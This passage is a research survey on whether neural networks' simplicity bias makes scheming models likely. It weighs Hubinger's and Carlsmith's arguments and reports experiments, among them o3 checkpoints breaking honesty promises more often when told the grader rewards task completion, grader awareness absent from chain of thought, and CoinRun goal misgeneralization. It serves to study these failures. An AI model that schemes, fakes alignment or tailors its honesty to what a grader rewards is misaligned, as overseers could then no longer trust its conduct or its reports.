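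Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10<sup>25</sup> times the average probability. That bias was still too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, each function's probability fell fast enough with complexity to cancel that growth, so every level of complexity had about the same total probability. If each function's probability instead fell by a factor of only 2<sup>0.8</sup> per bit, the functions at 120 bits would together have about a million times as much probability as the functions at 20 bits, although each one would be far less likely.

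A wider spread of starting weights might also affect how SGD moves, which would confound the comparison. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the trained networks' complexity using only the prior and the training data. The predictions matched the main trends for both versions. Networks trained on photographs and handwritten digits also generalized worse as the spread grew, but they were too large for the same calculation.

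### Whether SGD keeps the preference

The second claim needs a comparison between SGD and random sampling. Suppose someone draws random weights over and over and keeps only the networks that fit a training set *S* perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the chance of ending up with a particular function *f* that fits is

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where *P*(*S*) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. If SGD produces each function about as often as this procedure would, then SGD adds little bias of its own, and the prior of the untrained network decides the outcome.

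In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two on a large scale. In their main experiment, a network with two layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They trained it a million times from different random starts and recorded how each trained network labeled the same 100 test images. They treated each pattern of 100 labels as one function, which gives about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible functions.

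SGD and random sampling concentrated on the same few functions. Tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and their frequencies under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions found by both methods made up 97.70% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the sampled ones. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for sampling. The two methods' frequencies were also correlated on clothing images, film reviews and radar data on the ionosphere, and with several variants of SGD.

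Sampling random networks until one fit 10,000 images would have taken far too long, so the researchers relied on the fact that an infinitely wide network with random weights behaves as a Gaussian process, whose probabilities are easier to calculate. For the type of loss that classifiers normally use, they needed a second approximation, and the match was looser. They also could not measure how often SGD finds functions that make many errors, because those functions never appeared in their samples.

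The agreement is less surprising because, in the same paper, errors on different test images were nearly independent. This means one can estimate the probability of a whole pattern of labels from the error rates on single images. Much of the agreement may therefore arise because SGD and random sampling misclassify the same few difficult images at similar rates. That is still evidence of a shared bias, but it is weaker than agreement over 10<sup>30</sup> separate possibilities would be.

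The definition of a function matters even more for safety, because two networks that label the 100 test images alike count as the same function even if they label other images differently. If the test contained only blue squares and red triangles, a network that used color and one that used shape would count as the same function. The seven-bit experiments avoid this problem because they cover every possible input, which no one can do for images or text.

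### Guessing weights until the network fits

When the training set is very small, researchers can sample networks at random without approximations. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested an optimizer they call guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network labels all the training examples correctly. It uses no gradients, so any accuracy on new examples can't come from SGD. On the small tasks where the method was practical, its test accuracy was comparable to SGD's.

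Their explanation, which they call the volume hypothesis, is that SGD finds solutions that generalize well because such solutions fill far more of weight space than bad ones, so almost any search that reaches low training loss will find one.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used the same procedure and got the opposite result. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), their tasks had two classes and at most 32 training examples, and the networks found by guessing generalized worse than those trained by SGD. Using wider networks improved the results of SGD but not of guessing. Peleg and Hein attribute the earlier agreement to the way Chiang and colleagues initialized their networks and normalized the loss. Yang and colleagues then estimated volumes on larger training sets with methods from molecular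 simulation. In many of their tests, typical solutions with low training loss generalized at least as well as those from SGD, although in one case the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They built networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. The smallest network has 75,958 weights. Choosing weights at random would almost never produce a network that fits hundreds of examples in ten classes, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time, and becomes less likely to move to a combination of training and test accuracy the more often it has visited that combination. The size of the correction needed to keep the visits even shows how many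 networks have each combination, though the slowest run took 645 hours.

The table gives test accuracy for the smallest network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among networks with no training errors. Full gradient descent uses every training example at each step.

| Images | Training examples | Random | SGD | Full gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
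| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training (SGD) generally shrinks as the data grow, which would reconcile the earlier results. The drop between 30 and 300 examples is large and appears in all six combinations of network and dataset. The trend is less clear between 300 and 600 examples, where SGD's advantage grew slightly in three of the six. At 600 examples, it was still between 6.7 and 11.7 percentage points.

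The conclusion also depends partly on how the gap is measured. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so differences in accuracy tend to shrink as every method improves. On MNIST, random solutions in the smallest network made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Dataset size probably explains part of the dispute, but these experiments don't establish that the gap would close with enough data.

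Pakman and colleagues also object to treating volume as the basic explanation. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the test data as well as on the weights and the training set. They prefer to say that the architecture favors simple functions, and that good solutions fill a large volume when the target is simple.

### Measuring volume in a language model

Nora Belrose, co-author of the AI Optimists essay, has worked on measuring these volumes in larger networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network and move its weights in a random direction until its outputs differ from the original outputs by more than a small threshold. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate how much of weight space behaves almost like the trained network, and so how likely random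 starting weights are to fall there.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose put that chance at about one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>, but the figure is very uncertain. The simplest version of the estimator usually gives volumes that are too low by millions of orders of magnitude, because most of the volume comes from a few directions in which the region extends very far, and random sampling misses them. Scherlis and Belrose correct for this by sampling the flatter directions more often, but they don't know how accurate the corrected estimates are.

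Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute numbers. One experiment compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one trained normally and the other with an added term that rewarded poor performance on a set of held-out images. The second generalized worse. It occupied a smaller volume than the first by the end of training, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but a larger one for much of training.

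Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of the hypothesis, that training samples exactly from the Bayesian distribution, is probably false for real networks. They find a weaker form reasonable, in which SGD's chance of reaching each separate low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, even if SGD doesn't sample evenly within it. Their measurements don't test this weaker form directly. A direct test would have to measure how often training ends in each region, which could take a great many training runs for a language model.

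### A bias that depends on the design

A neural network's preference for simple functions depends on its starting weights and its activation function. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference in a tanh network by changing the starting weights. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed it by replacing the ReLU activation function. They used an outer training loop to search for the function that made a network generalize best on a given kind of task, then compared the results with ordinary ReLU networks.

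Searching for a better activation function barely improved image classification. When the search began from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth variant that is already widely used. But when networks had to predict the class number as a quantity from the same images, learned activation functions did clearly better, and the resulting networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, plain ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. A small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can greatly change the correct answer, and a bias toward smooth functions makes such jumps hard to learn.

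Teney and colleagues also found that when several features predicted the label, changing the steps could steer a network toward different ones. This suggests that the preference for color over shape in the earlier examples may come partly from how the networks were designed. On photographs of house numbers, networks with the same measured complexity but different steps reached different accuracies, so the steps must have affected some aspect of the bias other than complexity.

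The small scale of the experiments is another reason for caution. The most direct tests use seven-bit inputs, a hundred test images or a few hundred training examples, and the networks are tiny compared with current language models. Language models also don't usually fit their training text perfectly, so the idea of a random network that makes no training errors doesn't directly apply to them. Mingard and colleagues themselves suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

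### Whether simplicity explains the success

Even if networks do favor simple functions, no theorem links a function's simplicity to its performance on new data, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. They add that simplicity depends on the language of description, so a function with a short description in one code can have a long one in another. In the seven-bit experiments, for example, the Lempel-Ziv score depends on the order of the 128 inputs, and reordering them could make a regular string look like noise.

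Instead of choosing a language, one could let the network define it by calling a function simple when random weights often produce it. The code words described earlier would then measure simplicity, but random networks would favor simple functions by definition. The experimental result is informative because measures that people devised for other purposes, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity and formula size, rank functions in largely the same order as how often random weights produce them.

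There is a theorem that connects such a prior to good performance, and Valle Pérez and colleagues use it. If a learning method samples from the prior and keeps only functions that fit all *m* training examples, then its expected error ε on new data of the same kind satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

except with a small probability δ. Simplicity doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. The important quantity is *P*(*S*), the chance that random weights fit the training labels.

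For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 digits in two classes, the theorem's upper limit on the error was 13.4%, and the actual error was 2.3%. That limit corresponds to random weights fitting all the labels about once in 10<sup>620</sup> draws. Flipping a coin for each label would succeed about once in 10<sup>3,010</sup> tries, so the network's prior makes these labels far more likely than coin flips do. For another network, trained on CIFAR-10, the limit was 51.8%, which is no better than guessing between two classes, while the actual error was 34.1%. These limits assume that SGD samples roughly as the theorem requires, which is disputed.

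Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that related bounds are tight only when the prior suits the data, which is an assumption about the problem being learned. Good test results are evidence that a network's prior matches the data, and simplicity is one plausible explanation for the match. The data might have simple patterns because the world does, or partly because of how people collect and organize the data.

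### From functions to goals

For safety arguments, this evidence supports the claim that training is more likely to produce some functions that fit the data than others. There is good reason to expect a trained network to compute a much simpler function, by several reasonable measures, than a typical one that fits the data.

The evidence gives much less support to claims about which goals are simple. These experiments measure the complexity of output strings or logical formulas, or how sharply a function changes. None of them ranks goals by complexity and then tests which ones SGD produces. The length of a goal in English, as in Byrnes's example of "HELPFULNESS" and "AARDVARK", may have little to do with how many weight settings would implement it.

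Even a reliable ranking of goals by complexity would not show which kind training favors. The probability-complexity bound implies that each complex function is unlikely, but not that any particular simple one is likely. Complex goals could also be more likely as a group because there are more of them, as complex functions were in Mingard and colleagues' weakly biased network. To tell what training favors, one would also need to know how fast probability falls with complexity and how many goals exist at each level of complexity.

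The choice of simplicity measure could also reverse the conclusion. A model that behaves well until it recognizes a certain signal could count as simple by program length, which is Hubinger's measure, but complex by smoothness, which is Belrose and Pope's, because a short program might still change its behavior abruptly when the signal appears. The two measures mostly agree on seven-bit functions, but nobody has tested which of them predicts what SGD does with a model capable of scheming.

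## Whether a bias toward simplicity favors scheming

The argument that simplicity favors schemers is so far theoretical. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger first counts the possible models that are internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned (his "Christs", "Luthers" and "Pascals"), then compares how much code each kind would take.

### The shortest objective of each kind

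Hubinger pictures a capable model as having three parts. A world model contains what the model knows, an optimization procedure works out how to reach a goal, and an objective specifies the goal. He doubts that real networks divide so neatly, but he expects conclusions from this picture to generalize. By complexity he means the length of the code one would need to write down the algorithm that the weights carry out. That length is roughly a sum over the parts:

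$$K(\text{model}) \approx K(\text{world model}) + K(\text{optimizer}) + K(\text{objective})$$

Hubinger assumes that all three kinds of model fully understand the world and what the developers want, so they need the same world model. They also need about the same optimizer, because all three must solve the same hard tasks. Those two terms cancel, and only the length of the objective differs. He compares the shortest objective of each kind, which he considers a good approximation when training strongly favors short code.

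A Christ has to store the whole training objective. A Luther can store a pointer, which is a short description of something in its world model, such as "whatever the developers intend", but the pointer must pick out the right thing in every situation that comes up in training. A Pascal can store any long-term goal, such as getting gold coins. Its goal doesn't mention the developers' wishes, because the model works those out from its world model whenever it acts.

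The following lengths, in bits, are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Kind of model | Objective when the task is simple | Objective when the task is complex |
|---|---|---|
| Christ | 20 | 5,000 |
| Luther | 40 | 300 |
| Pascal | 30 | 30 |

The Christ model has the shortest objective for the simple task. For the complex task, the Pascal model's objective is 270 bits shorter than the Luther model's and far shorter than the Christ model's. Hubinger concludes that a bias toward simplicity must eventually favor schemers as developers train models for more complicated tasks. He is less worried about models that only learn to predict text, since the objective of prediction may be simple enough to store directly.

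### Speed as a counterweight

A schemer's objective is short, but the schemer needs extra computation to act on it. A Christ acts directly on its goal, while a Pascal that wants gold coins first has to reason that it will get more of them later by doing what the developers want now. Hubinger accepts that a bias toward fast algorithms would favor honest models, but he doesn't expect this to help much because he thinks such a bias makes models worse at their work.

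Hubinger's evidence is a pattern called double descent. As developers enlarge a network, its error on new examples often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the network can first fit its training data, and then falls again. He shows such a curve for language models trained to translate. Choosing the least computation that fits the data would mean choosing the smallest network with nearly perfect training results, which has the worst test loss on his graph. He infers that real-world patterns tend to be simple to describe but not fast to compute, so developers who want capable models will move away from favoring speed.

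The curve only weakly supports that conclusion. A narrower network does less computation, but it also has fewer weights, so the same peak could be evidence against choosing the network with the fewest parameters, which is one way to measure simplicity. Hubinger's explanation is that a larger network makes more algorithms available to SGD, which then selects a simpler one. He predicts that the peak would disappear if one could make algorithms available in order of simplicity, which would be a much better test. The curve also shows only the extreme case of minimizing computation. A mild penalty on a few extra steps of reasoning might be enough to discourage scheming, and the curve doesn't show how much that penalty would worsen performance.

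Hubinger also considers a bias toward low average computation, which developers might create by encouraging a short chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). He guesses that the model would then skip scheming on easy inputs but not on hard ones, where it has to reason at length anyway.

The size of the penalty developers would need depends on how far ahead the schemer starts. Hubinger describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", where each bit doubles the odds in the schemer's favor. Ten bits means odds of 1,024 to 1. Developers could overcome those odds by training about a thousand models and picking the honest one, provided they could identify it. Ten thousand bits means odds of about 10<sup>3,010</sup> to 1, and Hubinger thinks overcoming that gap might require a fundamentally different way of training. He doesn't know which figure is closer to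 the truth.

### Carlsmith's doubts about the premises

Program length depends on the choice of language, and a language with a built-in command for "be helpful" would make the honest objective very short. Theorists often set this problem aside because changing languages adds at most a constant to the length, namely the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Carlsmith is unsure when that constant matters. It could easily matter here, because a translator may take thousands of bits, while the programs for a schemer and an honest model might differ in length by only ten bits.

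Carlsmith prefers to measure an algorithm's simplicity by the number of weights a network uses to carry it out. This measure doesn't depend on a choice of language, and it suggests why SGD would favor simplicity, since any weights that one algorithm doesn't need can do something else that raises the reward. He warns against a third usage, in which "simpler" just means "more probable to begin with". In that sense, the claim that schemers are simple only repeats the counting argument.

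He also points out that the usual explanation for a simplicity bias doesn't fit goals very well. Simple rules may help a network predict the world because the world has simple regularities. But among goals that earn the same reward, none is more accurate than the others, so simple goals have no similar advantage. SGD might favor simple goals anyway, as a side effect of favoring simple predictions, but this is an additional assumption.

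Another premise is that all three kinds of model have the same optimizer. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating, and Carlsmith thinks this could take extra weights as well as extra time. Hubinger can answer that a general planner can already pursue one thing for the sake of another. That answer works if the model has a general planner, but much less well if it is a collection of habits that training built up for particular tasks.

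Carlsmith's most damaging objection is that a schemer has to understand honesty in order to fake it, so it can't save parameters by leaving the concept out. The only parameters that matter are therefore those needed to turn an existing concept into a goal. Even leaving the concept out would save little. If a model with a trillion parameters used 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, which Carlsmith considers a generous estimate, each concept would take about a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. Carlsmith also compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but once a model has both concepts, it isn't clear that pursuing one takes more parameters than pursuing the other.

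A reduced form of the simplicity argument can survive this objection. Suppose a model keeps its concepts in a numbered list, and a goal is a pointer to a position on the list. In Carlsmith's example, the developers' intended goal is at position 12,634, and some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first hundred. Writing the number 12,634 takes about 13.6 bits, and writing 100 takes about 6.6. The pointer to the scheming goal is therefore at least about seven bits shorter, which favors that goal by about 126 to 1 if each extra bit halves a goal's probability. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make the argument if one ignores the course of training, though he doesn't take the list literally.

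If, as this version assumes, SGD selects strongly for simple goals and the course of training doesn't matter, then a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever its training was about. Developers might train a model to collect gold coins and get one whose goal is to maximize hydrogen. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions, and most accounts of scheming describe goals closer to the training, such as acquiring gold forever. One could repair the argument by supposing that concepts that matter in training become easier to turn into goals. But the intended goal and the reward matter a great deal in training, so this would also make it easier for a model to pursue one of those.

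Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken the motive for scheming, because a schemer can't protect its goal by complying in training if SGD keeps simplifying that goal anyway. Hubinger answered that a model might still comply because it could turn out to be the kind of model that SGD favors. Carlsmith replied that a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest has no reason to expect this.

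### What fifty bits are worth

Carlsmith also estimates how much a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose the model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, about 10<sup>15</sup>, that could become goals. Each concept can have its own 50-bit code, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the honest model's goal has a code of average length and the schemer's needs almost no bits, the schemer saves at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of a trillion, or one part in 20 billion. Carlsmith takes this as a sign that the advantage is very small.

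The same saving looks very different under a prior that gives each goal a probability of 2<sup>−length</sup>:

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{honest})} = \frac{2^{-0}}{2^{-50}} = 2^{50} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15}$$

Both calculations are correct, but they assume different things about SGD. If SGD favors simple algorithms only because they leave spare weights that can be used to increase the reward, then 50 weights in a trillion would hardly affect the reward, and the randomness of training would outweigh the difference. If training reaches each solution with probability proportional to 2<sup>−length</sup>, then a model that is 50 bits shorter is 2<sup>50</sup> times as likely, as long as the models are otherwise equal.

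Many possibilities lie in between, as the constant *a* in Valle Pérez and colleagues' formula illustrates. If the probability of a goal fell as 2<sup>−*a*·length</sup>, a goal 50 bits shorter than another would be favored by about 34 million to 1 when *a* is 0.5, but only 32 to 1 when *a* is 0.1. The experiments on small networks don't provide a value of *a* for goals.

Under the steep prior, schemers can outweigh the honest model without having simpler goals. Suppose there are 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, each with a 50-bit code, and half of them would motivate scheming. Each goal then has the same weight, so the schemers together have 2<sup>49</sup> times as much weight as the single honest goal.

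However, a prior steep enough to make 50 bits decisive is equally sensitive to other small differences. Fifty bits is about six characters of text. If the extra strategic reasoning took 80 bits of code, or ten characters, the prior would favor an honest model by 30 bits, or about a billion to one, over a schemer whose goal was 50 bits shorter. Slightly worse predictions would matter too. If the extra reasoning made the schemer's predictions worse by an average of a thousandth of a bit per example, a learner that followed Bayes' rule would cancel a 50-bit lead after 50,000 examples. A pessimist who relies on this prior therefore needs to know the length of the code for strategic reasoning to within a few characters, which nobody currently knows.

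If SGD is not biased toward short objectives, Hubinger's argument fails at its main step, because a complicated task would no longer push training toward schemers. His reason for dismissing speed would also be weaker, since it assumes that simplicity is what makes models generalize. He would still have his separate argument about the course of training.

### Smooth functions and shallow networks

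In the AI Optimists essay, Belrose and Pope's case against schemers also rests on biases. One is a preference for functions that change gradually with the input, which they call low-frequency functions. For example, sin(*x*) has a lower frequency than sin(100*x*). A bias toward low frequencies should make a schemer's sudden change of behavior less likely.

Whether a change in behavior is gradual depends on how one describes the input. Adding the word "not" to an instruction barely changes the text but reverses the correct response, and language models learn to handle it. A network turns its input into internal features over many layers, so behavior that changes abruptly with the text might change gradually with a feature such as how likely it is that someone will check the answer. Training also doesn't have to teach the schemer the abrupt change directly, because if the model can plan, the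 change would follow from its goal once an opportunity appeared. A bias toward smooth functions would then have to prevent the planning itself, and Belrose and Pope's argument doesn't establish that it would.

Their other argument is that deep networks behave like ensembles, or collections, of shallow ones. In many modern networks, each block of layers adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it, so information can pass through a block or around it. Three blocks give eight routes from input to output: one skips every block, three pass through one, three pass through two, and only one passes through all three. If the short routes produce most of the output, the network has little capacity for a long chain of reasoning that starts from a hidden goal and ends in pretending to obey.

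This may limit what a model can do in a single pass through the network. But a model that writes out a chain of thought reads its own words back as input and can continue reasoning for thousands of passes. The argument would then show at most that a schemer has to write down its plans, which would still help the optimists because people can read them. Even that is doubtful, because a written chain of thought can leave out relevant considerations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic finding about its model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. This doesn't refute Belrose and Pope, since awareness of a grader takes much less reasoning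 than a plan to deceive one.

If networks lack these two biases, or if the biases don't apply to planning, Belrose and Pope lose their main positive argument that the probability of scheming is 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments and their doubts about whether a model has a separate part for its goal would still hold. Those doubts also count against Hubinger's division of a model into three parts. But neither point alone would show that scheming is improbable.

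### Reward-seeking in stages of an o3 run

Training experiments can't yet show whether training favors an honest model or a schemer when both score equally well. They do provide evidence about a related possibility involving reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. This process may teach the model to aim for the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking and define it by how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

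A reward-seeker and an honest model act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers told them apart by changing the models' beliefs. They trained two copies of a model, each on about 20 million tokens (word fragments) of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other's, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader and someone else because, in early trials, models that read about one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

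The team applied this method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Told the grader rewards finishing the task | Told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the earlier stage and by about 68 at the later one. In 14 coding evaluations that used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model's sensitivity to the grader also tended to rise over the run, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little.

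The later model broke its promise about as often before reading the documents, so the figure of 87% doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. The larger effect was that the model became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is still worrying, since it suggests that the model's good conduct depends on what it expects the grader to reward.

The result fits Carlsmith's point about reusing concepts better than it fits the prediction about hydrogen. A grader matters in every episode of reinforcement learning, and the later model seems to have made the concept of a grader central to its decisions. In 2022, Hubinger thought a model was unlikely to care about the reward signal itself, because it is usually complicated to specify in terms of the model's environment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* instead calls reward-seeking a simple goal that involves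 no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. If that is right, a model that wants reward for its own sake has a short objective and avoids the schemer's extra computation, so it does well on both of Hubinger's criteria.

But the experiment doesn't show whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that pleases the grader to protect some other goal. For example, a schemer that wanted to maximize hydrogen would also have followed the grader.

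The effect also doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't undermine the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

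### Why varied training may favor general strategies

Reward-seeking could spread without any bias toward simplicity, just because it earns more reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to predict such changes, which its developers borrowed from population genetics. They measured how common a behavior was before reinforcement learning and how far its reward exceeded that of the alternatives. In the simplest equation of this type, the logarithm of the behavior's odds, *L*, changes at a steady rate:

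$$L_t = L_0 + c\,g\,t$$

Here *g* is the behavior's advantage in reward, *t* is the number of training steps, and *c* is a constant for the training method. The Beam developers fitted *c* to a single run, then used it to correctly predict whether different reward functions would make a given misbehavior more or less common.

In this kind of equation, a 50-bit head start is about 34.7 on the scale of *L*. If honest behavior had a steady advantage that added 0.01 per step, it would overcome that deficit in about 3,500 steps. If the two behaviors earned the same reward, *g* would be zero and the odds would stay at their prior value. Real training can also reinforce only behavior that the model tries, and a behavior with a probability of one in 10<sup>15</sup> would almost certainly never appear in a billion attempts.

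A trait can also spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated a small policy that was rewarded for the quality of its actions, with an unrewarded trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If goals behave the same way, a goal might spread because it happens to accompany competent behavior, whether or not the goal is simple.

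Most arguments about why traits spread in training are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

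Training in many environments can favor a general strategy over tricks that each work in only one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either with a trick specific to that environment or with the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Each trick starts with a weight of 1 and the general strategy with a weight of 1/64, and every 100 updates double the weight of any strategy they reinforce. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, both weights have doubled ten times, so the trick still has 64 times the weight of the general strategy. If the same updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each trick doubles only once, to 2, while the general strategy doubles ten times, to 16, which is eight times the weight of any trick.

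Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start with a very low probability and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. For reward-seeking to dominate, each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor. These results assume that what a model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the others. They also don't separate selection from simplicity very well, because one rule that works in ten environments is usually shorter than ten separate rules.

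Doing what the developers intend is a general strategy too. Varied training would reinforce it wherever the graders reward the intended behavior, so variety favors reward-seeking over honesty only to the extent that the graders make mistakes a model can exploit. A schemer that copies the reward-seeker's behavior earns the same reward, so selection by reward can't separate the two, and which one training produces still depends on inductive bias.

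## Compression and the learning of proxy goals

Hubinger's simplicity argument compares only the lengths of the models' goals, because he assumes that all the models do equally well in training. In practice, a simple rule often makes more mistakes than a complicated one. The compression account weighs length against mistakes by treating learning as a search for the shortest complete description of the training data. Adding a rule shortens that description only if the rule saves more bits than it takes up.

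### Weighing a rule against its mistakes

Suppose you want to send someone the correct labels for a set of pictures that they already have. You could list the labels one by one. You could also send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct the rule's mistakes. This second method is a two-part code. For a rule *p* and *N* examples, its total length in bits is

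$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Under the minimum description length principle, the best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of two terms. The first term is the length of the rule. The second depends on how much probability the rule gives to each correct label. A label with probability 1 adds nothing, and one with probability 1/2 adds one bit.

For example, suppose there are two equally common labels. A shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and gets 1% of cases wrong. The intended rule takes 5,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut costs

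$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits per example}$$

The shortcut starts with a lead of 4,950 bits, and its mistakes use up that lead after about 61,000 examples.

| Examples | List of labels | Shortcut | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 bits | 52 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 131 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 858 bits | 5,000 bits |
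| 100,000 | 100,000 bits | 8,129 bits | 5,000 bits |

With very little data, memorizing the labels takes the fewest bits. As the dataset grows, the shortcut takes the fewest over a long range of sizes, and after that the intended rule does. If the shortcut were wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the intended rule would need about 434,000 examples before it took fewer bits than the shortcut. If the shortcut were never wrong in training, the intended rule would take 4,950 more bits than the shortcut, however much data of the same kind were added.

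This is the steep prior from the fifty-bit calculation with a term added for mistakes. A rule is twice as probable if its total length, including the bits needed to encode its mistakes, is one bit shorter. After 1,000 more examples past the threshold, the total for the intended rule is about 81 bits shorter than the total for the proxy, so an ideal compressor would switch rules quite suddenly.

According to the safety argument, AI systems will tend to learn proxy goals because these are often simpler than the intended goal. A proxy goal matches the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. On the compression account, whether a system learns the proxy depends on how much simpler the proxy is, how often it fails in training and how much data there is.

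### The agent that ran right

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper used CoinRun, a video game where the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

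The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it with coins in random places. It still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. An agent like this collects some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

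A good compressor would behave much the same way, because a description of successful play doesn't need to mention the coin if it is always at the right-hand end of the level. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level learned to reach coins anywhere.

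In other tasks, agents needed more exceptions before they stopped following a proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in small grid mazes and varied the share of levels in which a proxy failed. When the cheese was usually in one corner, agents kept going to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. When the cheese was usually on a dish, agents stopped following the dish once the two were apart in about 1% of levels.

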